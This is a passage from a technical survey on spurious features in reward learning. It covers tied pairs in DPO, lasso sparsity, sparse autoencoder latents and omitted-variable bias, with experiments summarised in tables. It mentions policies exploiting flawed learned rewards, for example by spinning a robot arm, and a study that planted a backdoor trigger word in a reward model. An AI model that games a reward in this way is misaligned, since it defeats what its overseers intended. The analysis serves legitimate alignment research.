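Adding four tied pairs per ordinary pair removes length from the fitted reward but also halves the accuracy coefficient. The ties contain no information about accuracy but count towards the average loss, so the ℓ1 penalty becomes larger relative to the evidence from ordinary pairs.

A smaller penalty doesn't solve this. With a penalty of 0.01, removing length takes 49 ties per ordinary pair and again leaves the accuracy coefficient at 0.5. The lasso also returns (0.5, 0) with no ties and a penalty of 0.5. With uncorrelated features, a feature enters the model when the inner product of its column with the labels exceeds the total penalty, and a tie with label 0 adds nothing to that inner product (own calculation).

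The analyst can reduce the damage by rescaling the columns to equal norm after adding the ties. Length varies in every pair and accuracy in only a fifth of them, so rescaling penalises length more heavily relative to accuracy. The fitted coefficients become 0.78 for accuracy and 0 for length. Refitting accuracy alone by least squares restores its coefficient to 1 (own calculation).

If length has its own column, however, an easier solution is to fit the biased labels without ties and then set the length coefficient to zero, as *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* does. In the example, this gives (1, 0). Ties are more useful for neural reward models, which have no separate length coefficient to set to zero.

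Setting the coefficient to zero after the fit is also more accurate than adding ties when the features are correlated. Suppose accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.6. Unlimited ties force the length coefficient to zero during the fit, so the accuracy coefficient absorbs part of length's effect and becomes 1.3 instead of 1. If completeness also matters but is uncorrelated with both, its coefficient stays correct, and the model overvalues accuracy relative to completeness by 30% (own calculation).

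### Mean bias and correlation in direct preference optimisation

Moya and colleagues analyse ties in DPO for a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features. Let μ be the average feature difference between chosen and rejected answers, and let Σ be the Gram matrix. While the predicted reward differences are small, the change h in the policy's coefficients satisfies

Σh = (2/β)μ

The paper identifies two sources of reliance on length. If chosen answers are longer on average, the length entry of μ is non-zero, which the paper calls mean spurious bias. The other is the leakage between correlated features described earlier, which enters through Σ. By the main theorem, either source "generically" gives length a non-zero coefficient.

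"Generically" leaves room for exact cancellation, and cancellation happens in an important case. Suppose choices depend only on accuracy, and length has a correlation of ρ with it, as in normally distributed data with unit variances. If chosen answers are more accurate by m on average, they are longer by ρm on average. Solving the equation gives

h = (2m/β, 0)

so the two sources cancel and length gets no weight (own calculation). The paper assumes that changing a spurious feature never changes a preference, which is exactly this case when the features are jointly normal. Longer chosen answers are therefore not sufficient evidence of label bias. The analyst needs to check whether they are longer than their accuracy would predict.

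Balancing the data so that chosen and rejected answers have the same average length can therefore make matters worse. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that cancelling the mean bias does not remove the leakage. With a correlation of 0.6 and a mean length difference of zero, the formula gives length a negative coefficient, 0.6 times the size of the coefficient on accuracy (own calculation), so the model would learn to penalise length.

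Stopping training early can still leave some reliance on length, because the first gradient step follows μ. In the squared-error version with a correlation of 0.6, gradient descent from zero raises the length coefficient to 0.24 before lowering it. At that peak, the accuracy coefficient is 0.61 (own calculation). In a simulation by Moya and colleagues where choices depended only on causal features, the spurious weights similarly overshot and then drifted downwards over 15,000 training steps.

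For ties, they prove a bound on the size of the spurious coefficients relative to training without ties. If spurious differences are uncorrelated with each other, with variance v in ordinary pairs and w in ties, and a share α of the data are ordinary pairs, the ratio is at most

αv / (αv + (1 − α)w)

With equal numbers and equal variances, this is one half, as in the regression example. The theorem also requires that mixing in ties doesn't strengthen the combined effect of mean bias and leakage. Ties could strengthen it when several spurious features interact.

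### Experiments with tied pairs

Moya and colleagues tested tied pairs on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they trained with DPO to choose between two hotels. A quality score based on price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes, including building age and lobby size, correlated with this score during training but did not affect it.

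The model without ties trained on 5,000 pairs. For the tie-trained models, 30% of the data were near-ties with random labels. In "informative" ties, one hotel had the best possible values on the spurious attributes and the other had the worst. In uninformative ties, the slightly better hotel also had the better spurious attributes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Spurious attributes in the test data | No ties | Informative ties | Uninformative ties |
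|---|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92.3 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| No correlation | 74.0 | 82.9 | 81.9 |
| Reversed correlation | 64.2 | 86.7 | 76.9 |

Informative ties greatly improved accuracy under the reversed correlation without reducing accuracy on familiar data. The model still relied somewhat on the spurious attributes, because its scores differed between rows, and a model that ignored those attributes should score about the same in every row. In a separate test with five repetitions, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when half the data were ties. The first 10% of ties accounted for about half of this gain.

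A small neural network showed the same effect. Its accuracy under the reversed correlation was about 25% without ties, well below chance, and about 70% when a quarter of the data were ties.

Neither experiment involved biased annotators. The hotel labels followed the quality score, so that experiment tested whether ties help with correlated features. In the neural network experiment, both the causal and the spurious features were noisy indicators of a hidden quality variable that determined the labels. The spurious features therefore contained information that the causal ones lacked, so the best predictor for the training data would have used them. Ties should reduce reliance on spurious features in all these cases, but a direct test of label bias would need annotators who reward the wrong attribute.

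The experimenters also had a formula that showed which hotels were equally good. With real answers, someone has to judge which are equally good. Commenters on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, discuss an evaluator who can check only whether answers look good after careful inspection. According to one reply, ties based on this check can reduce the model's reliance on superficial appeal but can't take it beyond what careful inspection can reveal.

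Small errors in judging ties are tolerable. In the regression example, if the accuracy difference between tied answers had a variance of 0.1 and was independent of length, adding one tie per ordinary pair would lower the accuracy coefficient only from 1 to 0.91 (own calculation).

### Which ties help most

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues ask which ties to use when training on all of them would cost too much. Let d be the difference in spurious features within a tie and m the reward difference that the current model predicts for it. Averaged over both possible winners, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the spurious coefficients is

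(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

A tie has no effect if the model already predicts the same reward for both answers. Otherwise, its effect grows with the predicted difference in reward, up to a limit.

The most precise selection rule also accounts for how the rest of the model would readjust, which requires the curvature of the loss. The paper proves that, under log-linear assumptions, choosing the ties with the largest predicted effect is optimal for small changes. Some ties have a negative predicted effect, meaning they would increase reliance on spurious features. In a simulation with a linear model, the predictions had the right sign for 99.8% of ties.

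A rule that needs less computation chooses the ties with the largest absolute predicted reward differences. The paper proves that this rule is best on average among rules that use only these differences, if the spurious differences in the ties are normally distributed with the same correlations as in ordinary pairs.

With 500 ties on a version of the hotel task, this rule reached 92.1% accuracy under the reversed correlation, compared with 74.6% for randomly chosen ties. In another task, the safer of two answers was always preferable, but it usually had more emojis in training and fewer in testing. Accuracy there was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The advantage shrank as the number of selected ties approached the size of the full pool.

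The rule could make the model worse if some pairs are wrongly labelled as ties. In the regression example, the biased model predicts a difference of 0.5 for a true tie whose answers differ by one unit of length. It predicts a difference of 1 for a mislabelled pair whose answers have equal length but differ by one unit of accuracy (own calculation). The rule would therefore select the mislabelled pair first, and training on it would weaken the accuracy coefficient.

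The experimenters avoided this problem by starting with the preferred answer and changing only attributes they knew to be spurious. They replaced the seven hotel attributes or deleted the emojis. The method assumes that a suitable pool of ties exists, and the paper does not establish how to build one for natural preference data.

### Ties without a list of spurious features

Crome is meant to build ties without knowledge of which features are spurious. In its main construction, Srivastava and colleagues place two answers under an unrelated question and label the pair as a tie, because both answers are now useless. The answers still differ in length, formatting and style. The label assumes only that off-topic answers are about equally bad, which is much easier to defend than assuming that two relevant answers are equally good.

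Srivastava and colleagues varied Crome's training data to see which parts helped, and every variant with tied pairs did better than the one with counterfactual pairs alone. This supports using ties, but it doesn't show whether they corrected a bias in the labels or a correlation between features.

There is also a theoretical gap in the off-topic construction. Let relevance be +1 for answers to the right question and −1 for off-topic answers, and suppose the model can learn the product of length and relevance. A reward of

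0.25 · length + 0.25 · length · relevance

gives relevant answers 0.5 per unit of length and off-topic answers nothing. It fits the length part of the biased labels exactly, and every off-topic tie as well, so the length bias survives in full wherever it matters (own calculation). For the ties to work, the model must carry over what it learns from off-topic answers to relevant ones.

Another construction rewrites the worse answer until it matches the better one on the causal attributes. Both answers then address the right question, which closes this gap. But the label depends on a language model's judgement that the answers are equally good, and that model may have a length bias of its own.

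### Asking people for their reasons

Annotators could also say why they prefer an option. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a large box. In every training comparison the large box is red and the small one blue, so colour predicts the choices as well as size does. The reason "because it picks up the large box" identifies size as the feature that matters.

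In a linear regression with named features, a reason could simply lower the penalty on the feature it mentions. If the columns for size and colour were identical, even a slightly smaller penalty on size would make basis pursuit choose it. Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, works with learned features instead. A neural network turns each trajectory into a vector x, while a frozen language model turns the task description into a vector w and the reason into a vector v. The reward is ⟨x, w⟩. The method splits x into a part parallel to v and a part at right angles to it, so the reward from the parallel part is

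⟨x, v⟩⟨v, w⟩ / ‖v‖²

Training fits the part of the reward linked to the annotator's reason so that it explains their choice. One version of the method also pushes the rest of the reward to be equal for both trajectories. A less strict version lets the rest differ, but pushes the part linked to the reason to differ more. Another term stops that part from making up nearly all of the reward.

Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe on simulated robot tasks, including one where colour and size matched in training and the colours were swapped in testing. They report that its reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times the baselines' when such correlations changed, and that the resulting policies performed up to twice as well on new tasks. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a baseline that ReCouPLe beat by a factor of 1.5 must have scored 67% or less (own calculation).

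In the reward formula, the factor ⟨v, w⟩ comes entirely from the frozen language model and measures how similar the reason is to the task description. If this factor is zero, the reason can't affect the reward, however relevant it is to the task.

Giving the network a reason also doesn't guarantee that it learns the feature the reason refers to. If size and colour always match in training, the network can read colour from the image and place it along the direction for "large" while still satisfying every part of the training objective. To learn size instead, it needs other pairs or tasks in which the same reason applies but the colours differ, or a built-in tendency to read size correctly.

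ReCouPLe relies on annotators knowing and reporting their real reasons. This is plausible when they judge a robot picking up a box, but less so with length bias, which people may not notice in themselves. If an annotator picks an answer because it is longer but sincerely gives accuracy as the reason, the model will learn to treat length as a sign of accuracy.

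## Which features the reward is sparse in

The same reward can depend on one feature or on all of them, depending on how the analyst describes the answers. Suppose only accuracy matters, so the coefficients on accuracy and length are (1, 0). An analyst could instead record the features

u = (accuracy + length)/√2 and v = (length − accuracy)/√2

These contain the same information, but the coefficients are now (0.707, −0.707) (own calculation).

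This change of features is a rotation, which a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I describes. Replacing every feature difference z by Qz and the coefficients θ by Qθ changes no prediction:

⟨Qθ, Qz⟩ = θᵀQᵀQz = ⟨θ, z⟩

With 2,048 features, a random rotation turns a single coefficient of 1 into 2,048 coefficients, each typically about 0.02 in size. The ℓ1 norm rises from 1 to about 36, while the sum of squares stays at 1 (own calculation). The rotation therefore changes the lasso's predictions but not ridge regression's.

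Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that a method whose predictions don't change when the feature space is rotated can need a number of examples proportional to the number of features, even if only one is relevant. Logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. This saving depends on choosing features in which the reward is sparse.

Every linear reward has only one non-zero coefficient in a basis whose first axis points along θ, so sparsity is a real assumption only if the analyst chooses the features without using the reward. The analyst can't identify the right basis from the Gram matrix. If the Gram matrix is the identity, it remains the identity after any rotation, so incoherence holds in every rotated basis, but the reward is sparse in only some of them.

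### Reasons to expect sparsity

A reward is most plausibly sparse in named attributes, because people tend to invent words for qualities they care about. They can also say which attributes matter to them. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, a user who says they like a mushroom for its colour and shape implies that its weight may not matter.

But the analyst still has to choose among lists of names. Suppose people care only about the logarithm of the number of facts in an answer. If the list includes that number, one coefficient is enough. If it includes length and facts per word instead, the reward needs both, because

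log(facts) = log(length) + log(facts per word)

Length then has a coefficient of 1, although nobody values length for its own sake (own calculation). So whether a feature counts as causal can also depend on which other features are on the list.

There is less reason to expect the reward to be sparse in a language model's hidden units. The model's last layer multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, and Wh = (WQᵀ)(Qh) for any rotation Q, so rotating the hidden state and adjusting W to match leaves every output unchanged. The outputs alone therefore give no reason to expect a concept to line up with a single unit, although details of training may favour some axes. Researchers also suspect that models represent more concepts than they have units, which would force concepts to share units. As noted earlier, the small share of non-zero weights in Yao and colleagues' frozen-Llama experiment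 doesn't establish whether the reward is sparse in these units.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find a better basis. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a hidden state h of N numbers through a much longer list f of M numbers, called latents:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + … + f_M d_M + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has a direction dᵢ in the original space, and these directions form the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on ‖f‖₁, so that only a few latents are active for each input. Some versions instead keep only the k largest latents.

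This makes the description of each answer sparse, but the reward can still be dense. If the reward is linear in the reconstructed hidden state, with weights w, then

⟨w, ĥ⟩ = f₁⟨w, d₁⟩ + … + f_M⟨w, d_M⟩ + constant

The coefficient on latent i is ⟨w, dᵢ⟩, which is zero only if w is orthogonal to dᵢ. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses 16,384 latents for Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden state has 4,096 dimensions. If any 4,096 of the directions are linearly independent, w can be orthogonal to at most 4,095 of them, so at least 12,289 latents have non-zero coefficients. Most of these coefficients could be tiny. For example, if w equals one of the directions and the others are random, that latent has a coefficient of 1 and the rest are typically about 0.016 in size (own calculation). Such a reward is nearly sparse for prediction, even though almost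 every latent has a non-zero coefficient.

### Features that change during training

The recovery theorems treat the features as fixed. When a developer trains the whole network, the features φ(x) and the last layer's weights w change together, and for any c > 0

⟨w, φ(x)⟩ = ⟨w/c, cφ(x)⟩

This rescaling divides ‖w‖₁ by c, which lowers the penalty without changing any reward, as noted for Yao and colleagues' whole-network experiments. Training can repeat this indefinitely, so the penalty has no fixed strength and puts no real pressure on the network to use fewer features.

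Autoencoders have the same problem, since smaller latents and longer directions give the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders* avoids it by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

Fixing the scale solves only part of the problem for reward models. Suppose each hidden unit is a linear function of the inputs, φⱼ = ⟨vⱼ, x⟩, and the developer penalises Σ |wⱼ|‖vⱼ‖, which rescaling can't reduce. The reward is then ⟨β, x⟩ with β = Σ wⱼvⱼ. By the triangle inequality, the penalty is at least ‖β‖, and a single active unit with vⱼ pointing along β achieves that minimum.

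If β = (0.5, 0.5) for accuracy and length, the last layer has one non-zero weight, but the reward depends equally on both inputs. The penalty ‖β‖ also stays the same under rotation, so it lacks the property that makes ℓ1 useful for selecting inputs (own calculation). To select among the inputs, a developer has to apply the sparsity constraint where the inputs enter the network.

### When a causal feature is missing

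A list of features can also leave out something that people care about. Split the design matrix into the included columns Z_I and the missing columns Z_M:

y = Z_I θ_I + Z_M θ_M + noise

An analyst who regresses y on the included columns by least squares gets

θ̂_I = (Z_IᵀZ_I)⁻¹Z_Iᵀy = θ_I + (Z_IᵀZ_I)⁻¹Z_IᵀZ_M θ_M + noise

The matrix in front of θ_M contains the coefficients from regressing the missing features on the included ones, so each included feature picks up part of the missing features' effect, depending on how well it predicts them with the other included features held fixed.

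Suppose accuracy and completeness each have a coefficient of 1 and length has a coefficient of 0. All three features have variance 1. Length has correlation 0.6 with accuracy and 0.5 with completeness, while accuracy and completeness are uncorrelated. The table shows the estimates from unlimited data (own calculation).

| Included features | Accuracy | Completeness | Length | Squared error, apart from noise |
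|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Completeness and length | – | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Completeness only | – | 1 | – | 1 |

When accuracy is omitted from the regression, length becomes the most important feature in the fitted reward. Completeness loses 40% of its weight even though it is uncorrelated with accuracy, because part of the variation in length comes from completeness and the regression corrects for it. Removing length as well restores the coefficient on completeness but makes the predictions worse, so an analyst who chooses features by how well they predict will keep length.

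As pairs accumulate and the penalty shrinks, the lasso approaches the same estimates of 0.6 and 0.8. Its conditions on the design matrix cover only the two included columns, so they can hold even when a column is missing. With binary choices, the unexplained part of accuracy also acts as extra noise. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model with σ = 1 and normally distributed features, the coefficients shrink to 0.49 and 0.65, but their ratio stays the same (own calculation).

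### Distractors, noise and hidden information

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) reports early systematic experiments on these problems, using simulated robot tasks with known rewards. The three main tasks are touching a target with a robot arm (Reacher), feeding a person, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

They produced trajectories of varying quality by mixing random actions into a trained policy, and used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. They then trained a small neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 pairs, and trained a new policy on that reward. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs.

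| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the poor policy trained on it than for the good policy, so the failure came from the reward rather than from its optimisation.

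Reacher's inputs included five causal numbers and eight distractors, such as the angular velocities of the arm's joints. Angular velocity correlated slightly with the true reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. The new policy exploited this weight by folding the arm and spinning it much faster than in the training data. Removing the distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number that remained. Test accuracy improved only slightly, so it would have been a poor guide to which inputs to remove.

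Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the main problem was that a causal feature was in the wrong form. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the network received the signed difference instead, from which it could in principle have computed the distance. In most of the training data the spoon approached from the front, where the two are closely related, and the learned reward encouraged the robot to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. Performance in the itch-scratching task also improved a great deal once the inputs included an indicator of whether the robot had scratched successfully.

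Label noise also hurt the policies while test accuracy stayed high. In one comparison, choices that followed a Bradley–Terry model disagreed with the true reward in fewer than 3% of pairs, but training on more pairs seemed to make the policy worse. A reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

Hiding information about the food reduced success in the feeding task from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view still succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the view was sufficient for acting well but not for learning the reward. The learned reward put more weight on one joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which affected the true reward. The omitted-variable formula describes this pattern, although it applies exactly only to linear regression. Tien and colleagues used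 neural networks without an ℓ1 penalty, so their results don't test the lasso.

### Systems that select few features

Later researchers studied parts of this problem. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti's water-carrying task concerned spurious goals. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025) greatly increased the number of distractors, adding noise inputs to three simulated walking, running and standing tasks until 70% or 90% of all inputs were noise.

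R2N starts by randomly removing some of the connections between the inputs and the reward network. During training, it repeatedly drops the weakest remaining connections and adds the same number where the loss gradient is largest. It applies a similar procedure to the agent's own networks. R2N learned faster than a baseline with ℓ1 regularisation in all three tasks. This fits the argument for making the input layer sparse, although the comparison doesn't isolate why R2N learned faster.

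The experiment measures robustness to irrelevant inputs by the true return of the resulting policy. The experimenters knew which inputs were noise but didn't report which connections survived, so the results don't directly measure agreement with the causal features. The noise is in a separate set of inputs. If they had rotated the inputs, each one would have contained both signal and noise, and removing connections could not have separated them.

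In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead select directions from an existing sparse autoencoder. They compare how often each latent is active in preferred and rejected answers, and keep the 128 latents that most favour preferred answers and the 128 that most favour rejected ones. A small reward network takes the inner products of the hidden state with these 256 directions as its inputs. The table shows test accuracy in per cent with different inputs, using Gemma-2-9B-it.

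| Input to the reward network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the latents | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Projections onto selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The full hidden state did as well as the selected directions or slightly better. Random directions did nearly as well as the selected ones, which suggests that information about preferences is spread widely through the hidden state. High accuracy with 256 inputs is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sparse in the selected directions.

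Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to filter training data for a language model. SparseRM did better than the full hidden state by 0.3 to 1.2 points, which they attribute to more robust features. This is some evidence of robustness to new answers, but the gains are small and they reported the best of five training rounds. These experiments don't measure agreement with known causal features.

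The selection step could easily favour spurious features because it considers one latent at a time. In the earlier example, five causal features each have a correlation of 0.4 with length. Each causal feature has a covariance of 1 with the reward difference, but length has a covariance of 5 × 0.4 = 2, so ranking features one at a time would put length first (own calculation). The data in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders* pose a similar risk, because the 1,000 high-reward solutions are longer than the 1,000 low-reward ones.

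*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features that change when an answer's meaning doesn't. The researchers reworded answers, added phrases such as a warning that the answer may be harmful, or inserted the trigger word for a backdoor hidden in one model. They kept the changes that reversed the reward model's preference, and called a feature unstable if the average difference in its value between the two answers shifted a lot after such a change.

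A classifier distinguished reworded pairs of safety answers from the original pairs with 94.6% accuracy using autoencoder features for a Llama-based reward model, compared with 50.9% using the raw hidden state. Some of this result may reflect the style of GPT-4o, which did the rewording. A learned correction restored 20.5% of the preferences reversed by rewording and 81.3% of those reversed by added phrases. It kept 93.8% of the original preferences correct for rewording and 96.1% for added phrases.

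These are measures of robustness, and a feature can be stable without being causal. For example, length counts as stable if rewording leaves the length of both answers unchanged, even if the reward model wrongly relies on it. The correction uses a weighted sum of all latents with no ℓ1 penalty, so it doesn't test whether a few of them would be enough.

### Explaining a dataset with a few features

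Movva and colleagues' 32 features are the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on differences between text embeddings. Larger dictionaries gave more redundant features and hardly improved prediction. An earlier workshop paper, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses preference data into written principles. A short list from such a method can be useful, but it is short partly because the method was designed to produce short lists.

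There is some evidence that the features match people's reasons. Movva and colleagues compared them with explanations that annotators wrote for 5,000 choices. A language model judge found that at least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, versus 33.3% for four random inactive features. This is better evidence than predictive accuracy alone, though people can be wrong about their own reasons.

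The features with the largest effects also differ between datasets. Reddit users prefer informal language, whereas annotators in two other datasets dislike it. If a single model were fitted to a mixture of these datasets, its coefficient for informality could be near zero even though informality matters in each of them.

Movva and colleagues estimate each feature's effect with a separate regression that controls only for length. Each coefficient can therefore include the effects of correlated features that the regression leaves out (omitted-variable bias). Correctness may not be among the features at all, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. They therefore exclude questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, which reduces the problem but limits the conclusions to subjective questions.

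A small dictionary can also merge features before the regression starts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two features, where the second occurred only together with the first. The latent mainly followed the first but also included about a quarter as much of the second, and a stronger ℓ1 penalty didn't fix this. In language models, they found some mixing of this kind at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much more at small sizes. They did not test dictionaries for preference pairs. If one latent combined accuracy with length, no regression on the latents could fully separate them.

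### Coherence of learned features

The dictionary's coherence determines whether one can recover the active latents from a hidden state. Recovering a sparse reward from those latents depends on a different matrix, the design matrix, which records how the latents differ within each preference pair.

One matrix can have low coherence when the other has high coherence. If two latents have directions at right angles but always change together across pairs, the dictionary's coherence is 0 and the design matrix's is 1. Two latents may also have opposite directions, one for the positive part of a quantity and one for the negative part. The dictionary's coherence is then 1, but if the quantity is normally distributed, the two columns of the design matrix have a correlation of only −0.47 (own calculation).

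Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that opposite directions occur in practice. Their version lets latents be negative, so one direction can stand for both directions in an opposite pair. They also replace restricted isometry with a weaker condition that covers only combinations of latents observed in the data, and find that their learned dictionaries approximately satisfy it. Their theorem assumes that no two latents always occur together. A repaired Crome theorem would need a similar assumption about attributes.

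Other work measures or assumes coherence of the dictionary:

- *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) uses an artificial dictionary of ten waves and their shifted copies. Coherence is 0.31 between different waves and 0.98 between copies of the same wave, so the classical theorem covers two active components in the first case and one in the second. The learned directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.94 with the true ones when few components were active, and 0.56 when about five were.
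- *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that its dictionary meets an incoherence condition, but the condition contains an unspecified constant, which makes it easy to satisfy.
- *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) assumes the classical coherence limit and an encoder that runs orthogonal matching pursuit, while ordinary autoencoders use a much simpler encoder.
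- *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives a coherence guarantee for dictionaries with a special structure.

By Welch's bound, 16,384 directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.0135, so even with an ideal dictionary, the classical theorem guarantees recovery of at most 37 active latents (own calculation). Some of the autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues tested have around 200 active latents. Other recovery conditions allow more, but as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, one has to check that the trained network satisfies them. Well-separated directions don't guarantee recovery. For example, three directions in a plane at 120° to one another add up to zero, so having all three equally active looks the same as having none active.

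*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that some features reappear in independently trained autoencoders and others don't, and that the stable ones carry most of the signal relevant to prediction. Nelson and colleagues prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary can allow different sets of active latents for the same input. Two analysts could therefore fit nearly the same reward and report different supports. Before interpreting a selected latent, an analyst should check whether it reappears after retraining.

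A dictionary of 32 features has only 496 pairwise correlations, so an analyst can compute them all. The classical theorem would cover five causal features if every correlation were below 0.11, which seems unlikely for attributes of natural answers because formatting, length and level of detail often change together. But with tens of thousands of preference pairs and 32 features that aren't nearly redundant, ordinary logistic regression can estimate all the coefficients without assuming sparsity. An ℓ1 penalty is more useful with 16,384 latents, where incoherence is much harder to achieve.
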